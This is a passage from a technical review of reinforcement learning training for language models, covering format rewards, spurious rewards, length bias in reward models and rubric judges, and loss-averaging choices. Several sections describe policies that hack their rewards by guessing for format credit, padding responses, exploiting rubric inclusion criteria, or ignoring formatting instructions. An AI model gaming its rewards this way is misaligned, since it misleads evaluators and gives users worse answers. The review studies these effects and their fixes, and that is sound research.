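Each P is the policy's current success rate on the question. Suppose the format bonus is 0.2. On an easy question, where 80% of responses are right and 95% are well formed, correctness has a weight of 0.80 and format 0.19, so correctness dominates. On a hard question, where 2% are right and 60% are well formed, correctness has a weight of 0.02 and format 0.12, so format weighs six times as much. Under the −2, −1, +1 rule, format would weigh fifteen times as much as correctness on the same hard question.

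Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policy tends to hack the reward on hard questions whose answers are easy to format. They also warn against the intuitive fix of making β negative to penalize wrong answers. Only the gaps α − β and β − γ appear in the formula, so lowering all three rewards by the same amount changes nothing.

The weights need some care, because even a large weight on format has little effect when nearly every response is already well formed. The risk of teaching the model to guess is greatest on hard questions where careful reasoning often fails to produce a boxed answer but guessing usually does.

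Their proposed correction divides each part of the reward by its success rate. On the hard question, a right answer would then earn 1/0.02 = 50 and a well-formed one 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. The two parts would then push on training in the same ratio, 1 to 0.2, on every question. They suggest estimating the rates from the sampled responses, but many groups on a hard question contain no right answer. In those groups only the format part is left, and dividing by GRPO's standard deviation would scale it back up to full size. The correction is derived from algebra, and the paper's experiments test a different training method.

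### Training on format alone

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested rewards that don't favor correct answers on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. For comparison, rewarding right answers raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding any response with a boxed answer raised it by 13.8 points, nearly half as much. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label raised it by 24.1. Other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often gained nothing from rewards like these.

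In a second experiment, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single question, repeated to fill each batch (*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*). The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, as high as when it was trained on 1,209 questions.

One of the questions that worked well had a slightly wrong reference answer. The correct wind speed is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, but the reference is 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of samples and 12.8 in 6.3%. Training on this question alone still raised MATH-500 accuracy to a peak of 74.0%, so most of the gain had little to do with learning the right answer to that question.

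Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement from training, whether on one question or many, to the model fixing its format, though some questions improved it beyond that. They tested this with a reward of 1 for any answer the verifier could parse. They also trained for 20 steps with no reward for answers, only a term that encourages more varied token choices, and MATH-500 accuracy rose to 63.4%. They report a similar improvement from the format reward and suspect that format is behind both. On the average of six benchmarks, however, the run without an answer reward gained only 7.4 points, compared with 18.1 from training on the single question, so format seems to explain less of the gain on harder tests.

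*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tracked the effect over time in two training runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One run gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, and the other gave 1 for any answer with valid mathematical formatting. Their accuracy curves matched for about the first 15 steps, which accounted for roughly 85% of the total improvement, according to the paper. After that, the format-only run barely improved through step 100.

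The final scores, averaged over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, another competition, show how much this depends on the starting model:

| Model | Before training | Reward for right answers | Reward for format only | Share of gain from format only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 77% |
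| Llama-3.1-8B, with extra pretraining | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 44% |

DeepSeek-Math-7B started at 1% on MATH-500, so it probably gave few readable answers, and learning to give them raised its score as much as training on the true reward did. For Llama and Mathstral, the true reward raised scores a good deal more than rewarding format alone.

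These runs capped responses at 3,072 tokens, which leaves little room for the long reasoning that training with a correctness reward can produce. That cap may partly explain the small gap on the Qwen models. The differences are also noisy. Each model answered each of the 30 AIME 2024 questions once, so a single question changes the score by 3.3 points.

### Competing explanations

A format reward does carry some information. A response that runs past the length limit never gets to its boxed answer, so the reward also favors finishing within the limit. Random rewards carry no such information, yet they helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B more, so that model's improvement must have had another cause. Gupta and Joshi offer three explanations.

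The first is clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping amplifies whatever the model already tends to do, even when the reward is meaningless. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code without running it, and spurious rewards raised the frequency of this behavior from 65% to over 90%. Models that have no useful behavior to amplify do not benefit.

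The second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark free of this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen2.5-Math's own technical report acknowledges possible contamination because the MATH dataset's training and validation sets are so similar. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that meaningless rewards, including format-only ones, lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

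The third explanation is the strength of the model. Its supporters calculate that the clipping bias is too small to provide a signal, and they report gains on models outside the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies use different prompts, clipping and models.

Neither clipping nor contamination seems to explain the full effect of format rewards. When Xin and colleagues rewarded format and moderate length with clipping turned off, the model still averaged 55.0, compared with 56.8 with clipping on. The same reward also improved scores on tests published in 2025, after Qwen2.5's release.

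The starting score may be too low. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the original study's team, reports a prompt that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who compared the results of several reinforcement learning papers with better-measured baselines, argue that a gain presented as improved reasoning should at least exceed what careful prompting achieves without training. The format reward's gain of 13.8 points would not pass that test on this model.

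### Reading a rising accuracy curve

Measured accuracy is the share of responses with a readable answer multiplied by the accuracy of those answers. If a model boxes 60% of its answers and 70% of those are right, it scores 42%. If training raises the boxing rate to 98% and changes nothing else, it scores 68.6%, a gain of almost 27 points with no improvement in the answers themselves. Plotting the two factors separately would show this, although the boxed answers may at first come from the easier questions, which would raise their accuracy.

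Lyu measured the effect in released models by scoring the same outputs with extractors from public code and with one that also accepts answers stated in the text. On three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, the average gain from reinforcement learning was 22.5 points with the public extractors but 4.0 points with the more tolerant one. Format therefore accounted for 82% of the reported gain across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models before and after training. The share was 77% when language models, instead of an extractor, read the responses. The models mostly gave their answers in ordinary sentences before training and used the box more often afterward.

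The share varies a lot with the setting. It was close to zero for a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it was also close to zero for extractors that read only boxed answers, because the models already boxed nearly all their readable answers there before training. Format gains on MATH-500 in other studies may therefore depend on prompts that left the starting model's answers unboxed, or come from something other than the box. Lyu chose which extractor to use on each benchmark, so the 82% does not apply directly to the gains the models' developers published.

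A team that has kept its own model's outputs can make the same comparison without retraining. A short run with a format-only reward gives another baseline. If the main run is no better than that baseline after 15 or 20 steps, the team does not yet have evidence that the correctness signal adds anything. Testing on benchmarks newer than the model guards against contamination, and trying a second model family helps show whether the result depends on peculiarities of Qwen.

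### When one format replaces another

Format can also make a model look far worse than it is. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. The instructions for GSM8K required four hash signs before the answer, while those for MATH, a dataset of competition problems, required a box. In three runs, the reward came from a reward model, a network that scores a whole response. After training, all three policies used the box everywhere, and their GSM8K scores fell from 32.0% to 0%. Their MATH scores rose from 19.8% to between 35.8% and 72.6%.

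Feng and colleagues call this format hacking. The reward models' scores didn't reflect the instruction about the hash signs, so the policies could ignore it without losing reward. When the team scored math answers with a rule that compared the final number, the same starting model reached 95.3% on GSM8K. It reached 93.7% with their own system, RLAR, in which an AI agent chooses or writes a scoring tool for each question. Qwen3-8B could evidently do the arithmetic already, and much of the rise from 32.0% probably came from putting the answer in the right place.

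## Keeping a reward model or judge from paying for length

Medical explanations and conversations need a learned scorer because no rule can score them the way a rule can check arithmetic. The scorer can be a reward model, which learns from recorded preferences, or a judge, which is a general language model that scores a response using grading instructions. Either may give longer responses higher scores.

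### How preference data teaches length

A reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person or another model preferred. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the chance that response 1 beats response 2 at

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the scores. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the recorded choices. Any feature that predicts the choices helps the fit, whether or not it is the reason for them.

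*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared preferred and rejected responses in four preference datasets and found that the preferred ones were longer on average in all four. Where users of a public chatbot-comparison site had voted, preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Where GPT-4 had judged responses on the AlpacaEval benchmark, the averages were 325 and 239.

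*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the longer response won only 56% to 63% of the preference pairs in three datasets. A reward model that scored responses only by which was longer would fit the 56% figure with a score gap of about 0.23. But if the responses in a group are about equally good, length may account for most of the difference in their scores. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which turns a small gap into advantages as large as those from a big one, as it does with a small format bonus.

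Reward models can also rely on length more than the data justify. When Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently a reward model ranked each training pair, its confidence stayed near zero for most pairs, meaning it had hardly learned them. Most of its confident rankings, including most of the wrong ones, put the longer response first. In one dataset, the correlation between score and length among eight responses to the same question averaged 0.72.

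### How much of the gain was length

Singhal and colleagues then asked how much of the improvement from training against such a reward model came from length. They fine-tuned Llama-7B models, trained them with PPO, and used three datasets:

- WebGPT has long answers to general questions, with preferences from human raters.
- Stack has technical questions from the StackExchange sites, with upvotes as the preference.
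- RLCD has conversations in which a model wrote both responses, one of them under instructions to be unhelpful.

To separate the effect of length from other causes of higher reward, they sorted responses by length into 20-token buckets and compared the average reward in each bucket before and after training. Suppose short responses average a reward of 1 and long ones 2, and training changes neither average but raises the share of long responses from 20% to 80%. The overall average rises from 1.2 to 1.8, even though the gain within each bucket is zero.

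They also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. It gave the highest reward to responses of a set target length, between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the dataset, and less the further a response was from that target. Simulated raters, built from OpenAI models, compared the resulting policies with the model before reinforcement learning.

| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain independent of length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
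|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because few responses from before and after training fell into the same buckets. A second run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the policy closer to its starting point, gave a share of 15%. Stack's share may be high partly because the starting model's responses were already close to the length limit.

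The win rates show that the learned rewards added little beyond a length target. Another comparison suggests that the simulated raters didn't just like longer text. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses from the untrained model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, while the policy trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training towards a target length evidently changed the content of the responses too, perhaps by making them more descriptive.

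### The remedies of 2023

Singhal and colleagues tried to correct the length bias by changing both reinforcement learning and the preference data. During reinforcement learning, they tried subtracting a length penalty from the reward, leaving responses over a length threshold out of the update (similar to DAPO's later overlong filtering), and strengthening the KL penalty. They balanced the preference data by dropping pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each length difference. They also added pairs in which the rejected response answered a different question, so that length could not explain the choice as easily.

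Each cell below gives the average length in tokens and the win rate against the uncorrected policy. A win rate under 50% means raters judged the responses worse with the remedy than without it.

| Remedy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Leaving out long responses | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
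| Balanced data | no result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Added mismatched pairs | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |

"Failed" means that the reward did not rise during training. The length penalty and leaving out long responses each failed on two of the three datasets. Leaving out long responses worked only on WebGPT, where it nearly halved response length without a significant loss in win rate. Balancing did best on Stack, where the responses became shorter than before training and still won more often. On WebGPT, balancing left a reward model that picked the preferred response only 52.6% of the time, hardly better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, although the data no longer favoured longer responses.

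These were small models from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how often the same remedies would fail today. The failures do show how much those reward models depended on length, because without it their scores often gave the language model too little to learn from.

### When length is worth paying for

A longer response can be better because it explains more. The bucket comparison attributes that improvement to length too, so the 98% of WebGPT's reward gain that came with length may include real improvement. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which introduces a verbosity benchmark, summarizes earlier work on judges that concluded longer responses win mostly because they carry more information.

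Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right length depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually wants detail, while someone who asks what gives garlic its spice wants a direct answer. Their reward model therefore computes

reward = quality + w × length score

Separate parts of the network produce the quality score and the length score. One loss term pushes the length score toward correlation with the token count and the quality score away from it. The network learns the weight w from the preferences, and w depends only on the question.

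On WebGPT, this adaptive model picked the preferred response 63.2% of the time, compared with 62.2% for an ordinary reward model, 59.1% after balancing the data, and 57.9% for ODIN, which separates out length and discards it for every question. Balancing also applies the same correction to every question. It lowered the ordinary model's error rate from 64% to 37% on the pairs that Bu and colleagues call length-neutral, but raised it from 19% to 44% on those they call length-sensitive. The adaptive model's error rates were 47% and 30%.

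However, Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs into these two classes by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses, not by what the question called for, so these figures don't show that the network recognizes which questions need detail. A separate test on four forum topics, including cooking and legal advice, is more direct. The adaptive model's reliance on length roughly matched how strongly people's ratings correlated with length on each topic. After reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the adaptive model averaged 228 tokens, compared with 198 for the starting model and 261 for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. With GPT-4o as judge, the adaptive model's policy won 37% of comparisons with the ordinary model's policy and lost 28%.

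### Stronger judges and longer responses

Length inflation persists even with stronger scorers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training Qwen3-8B with plain GRPO against a reward model doubled its average response length on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified reward raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with responses averaging 1,178 tokens, so a large improvement did not require longer responses.

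The direction of the bias depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on pairs of responses in which one was a padded version of the other. Three favoured the padded version, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and a Claude model slightly favoured the shorter one. When the short version was missing real content, all five usually chose the longer one, as they should.

Feng and colleagues report that policies trained against a GPT-5 judge wrote responses about 30% longer than policies whose rewards came partly from rules. Their detailed results show wider gaps. For Qwen3-8B, average length was 1,462 under the GPT-5 judge, 986 under RLAR and 693 under rewards hand-picked for each task. Training with the GPT-5 judge increased Qwen3-8B's average length by 37% and a Llama model's by 33%. It also produced the best conversation scores, 78.3 for Qwen3-8B against 74.8 under RLAR, but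 GPT-5 graded those conversations too, so the results don't show whether the extra length improved the conversations or only suited the grader.

### Rubrics that reward inclusion

To make judges more reliable, many teams now write a rubric for each prompt, which is a list of weighted criteria. The judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. This can create a new incentive to write longer responses. Suppose a rubric for a medical question has ten equally weighted criteria of the form "mentions X". A focused response that covers five scores 0.5. A response six times as long that covers eight scores 0.8, even if it buries the main advice and adds several false statements that no criterion addresses.

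Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in medicine and science. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked the results with a panel of three leading models. They first checked whether the training judge applied the rubric correctly. When the weak judge gave a medical response credit for a criterion it had not met before, the panel unanimously rejected that credit 39% of the time early in training and 65% at the end. With the stronger judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

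The second check tested whether a higher rubric score meant a better response. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the medical model trained with the stronger judge over the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher on completeness, but 2.91 lower on conciseness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 0.85 lower on factual correctness. Criteria that rewarded a response for including something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while those that checked truth or ruled something out carried only 8.6%.

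Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup once and present the link between the rubrics' makeup and the long, error-prone responses as a correlation. But if the panel has the common bias towards longer text, that bias would have favoured the trained model, so it would not explain why the panel preferred the untrained one.

Making these responses shorter may not make them better. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), one variant's responses were 42% shorter but no more appropriate to what the user needed. Grouping the rubric's separate criteria into structured protocols helped more. At an equal limit of 2,048 tokens, the policy trained this way won 83% of decided blind comparisons with ordinary rubric training in medicine and 79% in science. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds a reward for precision, which falls when a response contains incorrect or unnecessary material. Responses became 2.6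 times shorter while meeting about as much of the rubric. These results suggest that padding often comes from rewarding coverage alone, and that a team should fix what the rubric counts before limiting length.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each step so that the policy cannot rely on the same easy criteria every time. It scores all responses to a question against the same reduced rubric, which keeps the comparison within the group fair.

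In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a judge, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs. When the rewarded feature was slightly more common among successful responses early on, exploitation began by step 68 in one run and step 116 in another. When the feature's odds of appearing in a successful response were about half those in a failed one, exploitation took more than 450 steps to begin. They did not test length, but longer responses often meet more criteria, so a policy would probably find a length bonus early.

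### Comparing scores at equal length

Reward and length can rise together without a length bias, since the policy may have learned to give fuller answers. A team can check for bias by comparing scores with length held fixed. Singhal and colleagues' length buckets do this for a whole training run, if enough responses from before and after training have similar lengths. Another option is to build matched pairs of responses that differ in length but not in correctness.

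Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, built such pairs from GSM8K's arithmetic problems. For each problem they took a correct solution, a padded version of it, and a wrong solution about as long as the unpadded one. An unbiased reward model should rank the correct solution above the wrong one equally often with and without padding. An older reward model based on DeBERTa ranked the correct solution higher more often when it was padded. Several of the newest models did so less often, apparently because their developers overcorrected when training out the preference for length. A policy trained with these models might learn to be too brief.

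Correlations between score and length are easier to compute but can mislead if a team pools all its prompts. GRPO compares responses to the same question, so only the correlation within each question can affect the advantages. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-tested a published correction that fits a curve of reward against length across all prompts. The correction cut the average pooled correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037, but within questions the four newest reward models ended up penalizing length, three of them with a stronger correlation than before.

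A correlation of zero between length and score is not always the right target. The best method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) still left a correlation of 0.468 on one benchmark, and some of that may reflect longer responses that deserved their scores.

Evaluation of the finished policy also has to control for length, because a judge biased toward length will give high scores to the long responses that a biased reward encouraged. Evaluators can compare responses of similar length or adjust for length statistically. The Arena-Hard-v2 benchmark can make this adjustment by reanalysing the same judgments with length as an extra variable. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), the adjustment lowered the score of a policy trained with length control from 20.4 to 17.3, less than a point above the 16.6 of a policy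 trained without length control.

These checks are needed during training as well as before it. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, reports that correcting a judging model in advance often failed to prevent length bias once training began. The team watched for responses growing longer without solving more tasks, and recalibrated the judging model when they did.

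### Removing length inside the reward model

The best-supported current correction for an existing reward model is probably the one that Fein and colleagues propose, because it works in both directions and they tested it within questions. It needs no retraining:

1. Collect pairs of correct responses to the same questions, one concise and one padded. Their concise solutions averaged 171 words and the padded ones 477.
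2. Run each response through the reward model and record its hidden state, the list of numbers that the network computes at the last token, just before a final layer turns them into a score.
3. Average the hidden states of the padded responses, subtract the average for the concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for padding.
4. For every response scored from then on, remove the part of its hidden state h that lies along p: h′ = h − (p·h)p.
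5. Let the final layer compute the score from h′.

In a toy model whose hidden state has only two numbers, let p be (1, 0) and let the score be half the first number plus the second. A concise response at (1, 4) scores 4.5, and its padded version at (3, 4) scores 5.5. Step 4 turns both into (0, 4), so both score 4. If the model instead subtracted half the first number, padding would lower the score, and step 4 would remove that bias too.

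Fein and colleagues tested the method on five reward models by having each choose the best of 64 responses. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length among responses to the same question fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and quality after adjusting for length improved for four of the five models. On GSM8K, the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007 and accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, dropped from 70.1% to 69.3%. They count a drop within five points as no meaningful loss, but that margin is generous because only about five points separate the top five models on that test.

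Fein and colleagues used the corrected reward models to choose among finished responses but did not train a policy against them. Thousands of training updates put more pressure on a reward model than this selection does. The researchers also built a new direction from AlpacaEval data for the AlpacaEval test, so a direction built from arithmetic data may not work for medical advice.

Zhao, Cai and Zhu (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, train an ordinary reward model, fit a curve to how its scores vary with length, and use the curve to cancel that variation. The fit can be nonlinear, which helps if extra words stop raising the score beyond some point. But because the correction depends only on length, it treats padding and useful detail the same way.

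With any of these methods, the strength of the correction matters. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) varied that strength in a reward derived from a model's own estimates of correctness. Responses grew or shrank depending on the strength, because the policy followed whatever dependence on length remained in the reward.

### What else a correction changes

Length tends to go along with other features, so removing the reward for it can push a policy towards something else. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B against a current reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token, at three strengths including zero. Average length fell from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but on TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, it fell from 56% to 41%. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and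 became a worse guide to whether it was right.

The penalty caused the damage, since accuracy and confidence did not change in training without it. Lamparth and colleagues point out that hedging takes words, so penalizing length discourages it. Reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. In Fein and colleagues' tests, their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed doubt.

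A team that checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have counted this penalty as a success. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections for biases in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend measuring correctness, length, stated confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) on responses from policies optimized against the corrected reward. They also recommend repeating the test with at least two starting models.

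## Averaging the loss so that long wrong answers are not spared

A model may learn to write long wrong responses even when its training questions have answers that can't be guessed, an exact verifier checks the model's answers, and format earns no reward. The cause is then how the training program averages the loss, as in the example of the divisors of 360.

### Three ways to average

Let ℓᵢₜ be the loss on token t of response i, Lᵢ the number of tokens in that response, and G the number of responses in the group. Ignoring clipping, the loss on each token pushes that token's probability up or down in proportion to the response's advantage.

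- GRPO averages within each response and then across responses: (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ ℓᵢₜ
- DAPO adds up the losses of all tokens in the group and divides by the number of tokens: (1/ΣᵢLᵢ) Σᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ
- Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") divides by a constant M: (1/(G × M)) Σᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO in the paper that traced the bias to GRPO's formula. They suggest using the maximum generation length as M, and they drop the standard deviation from the advantage, which leaves Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r).

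Suppose a group has two right and two wrong responses, and each pair has one response of 1,000 tokens and one of 10,000. The advantages are +1 and −1 in GRPO and DAPO, and +0.5 and −0.5 in Dr. GRPO. If M is 20,000, the push on each token, in millionths, is:

| Response | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +250 | +45 | +6.25 |
| Right, 10,000 tokens | +25 | +45 | +6.25 |
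| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −250 | −45 | −6.25 |
| Wrong, 10,000 tokens | −25 | −45 | −6.25 |

The comparison within each column matters more than the difference in overall size between columns, which a team can offset with the learning rate. Under GRPO, each token of the long wrong response gets a tenth of the punishment that each token of the short one gets. Among the right responses, the same division gives each token of the short one ten times the encouragement. GRPO therefore tends to make right responses shorter and wrong ones longer. DAPO and Dr. GRPO weight every token in the group equally.

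DAPO and Dr. GRPO can still weight tokens differently from one group to the next. The formula in *DAPO* divides by the number of tokens in one group, so a token counts for less if its group contains long responses. *ARLArena* (2026), a framework for training agents, removes that difference by averaging over all tokens in the batch. Even then, DAPO's divisor grows as responses lengthen during training, while Dr. GRPO's divisor, M, stays the same.

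### Why equal weight per response causes a bias

GRPO gives every response the same total weight, but this does not follow from the aim of raising the expected reward.

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over the tokens. By a standard result in reinforcement learning, the gradient of the expected reward is the average, over sampled responses, of the advantage times the gradient of that sum. This formula does not divide by length. Subtracting the group's mean reward changes only the gradient's size on average, not its direction. Dividing by the response's length Lᵢ changes the direction, because Lᵢ varies between responses.

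Dividing by the standard deviation instead changes how much each question counts. It cannot favour long responses over short ones to the same question, because every response in a group shares the same standard deviation. In a group of 16, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 7.7 if one response is right and 16 if eight are. Without the division, they add up to 1.9 and 8. The division therefore roughly doubles the weight of a question answered correctly once in 16 tries relative to one answered correctly eight times, and it does the same for a question answered wrongly only once. This could affect length indirectly, since harder questions tend to draw longer responses.

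Removing the standard deviation seems to help mainly on easy questions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, compared common techniques within one training framework and found that removing the standard deviation made training more stable when nearly all responses to a question earned the same reward, but made little difference on hard questions. They got better results by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Neither change makes the advantage exact. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, show that in groups with mixed results, wrong answers to easy questions still get too small a penalty on average.

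### Evidence that the division lengthens responses

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH dataset, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They tested both trained models on the mathematics benchmarks AIME 2024, AMC, MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

In both runs, responses grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's responses kept growing, while Dr. GRPO's did not. On the benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong responses were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and its reasoning performance did not drop. The arithmetic predicts this pattern. But Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from removing the division by length.

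Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar pattern when trained with reinforcement learning after extra pretraining on mathematics. Under GRPO, accuracy and response length rose together, which many researchers take as a sign that long reasoning is emerging. Dr. GRPO curbed the growth in length, so the loss probably caused at least some of it.

The problem is also older than GRPO. PPO's formula does not divide by response length, but all five open-source implementations that Liu, Chen and colleagues examined did (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero). They suspect that the habit comes from pretraining, where programs pack text into sequences of equal length, so taking the mean over a sequence harmlessly divides by a constant. In reinforcement learning, the same code divides by a length that varies between responses. SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero are reproductions of DeepSeek's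 R1-Zero, so this bias may also have contributed to the growth in response length reported from those projects.

The DAPO paper argues that GRPO's averaging gives each token in a long response too little weight. As a result, the policy learned too little from good long responses and was not penalized enough for bad ones, and very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words. Response length and entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens, both rose in a way the paper calls unhealthy. The token-level loss limited both increases.

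It raised the AIME 2024 score by only one point, from 41 to 42. The team kept it because training was more stable and length grew "more healthily". As with dynamic sampling, the gain depends on what the recipe already contained. This recipe already had both rules for overlong responses, which may have dealt with some of the same problem.

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) tested division by response length on its own by adding it to an objective that lacked it. Training remained stable, but the results were worse. The paper's explanation, which matches Liu, Chen and colleagues' derivation, is that the division stops the update from approximating the gradient of the expected reward.

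The choice of average matters more when a model is designed to produce responses of very different lengths. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to choose between a brief mode and a long one. It uses DAPO's average because GRPO's would give weaker gradients to tokens in the long mode, which handles the hardest problems.

### What equal weight per token costs

If every token gets the same weight, long responses dominate the update. Suppose the two right responses in a group have 1,000 tokens each and the two wrong ones have 10,000 each. Ten elevenths of the tokens are then in wrong responses, so most of the update discourages those responses. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) objects that the balance between encouragement and discouragement depends on which responses happen to be longer. GRPO's averaging keeps the two sides equal by giving every response the same weight whatever its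 length, but the paper doesn't consider that fully satisfactory either.

Long responses also make the update noisier. According to Shen and colleagues, Dr. GRPO reduces bias but makes the gradients noisier. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) measured the noise by having Qwen2.5-7B answer one mathematics question 128 times and computing the gradient from each response. Each gradient's squared deviation from the average grew roughly in proportion to the response's length.

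From this they derive how noisy each average is relative to the size of its gradient. By their formulas, DAPO's and Dr. GRPO's averages are both about 74% noisier than GRPO's for the group of four in the table above. If all responses have the same length, the three averages are equally noisy.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B and 7B on mathematics and on CountDown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens. Every row below uses GRPO's advantage formula except the original Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the standard deviation. Scores are the share of correct answers, averaged over eight attempts per question.

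| Averaging | CountDown, 3B | CountDown, 7B | Mathematics, 3B | Mathematics, 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.811 | 0.827 | 0.509 | 0.573 | 0.680 |
| DAPO | 0.800 | 0.804 | 0.505 | 0.578 | 0.672 |
| Dr. GRPO, with GRPO's advantage | 0.781 | 0.790 | 0.502 | 0.576 | 0.662 |
| Dr. GRPO, original | 0.755 | 0.809 | 0.506 | 0.579 | 0.662 |
| VL Norm, strongest setting | 0.847 | 0.821 | 0.506 | 0.590 | 0.691 |

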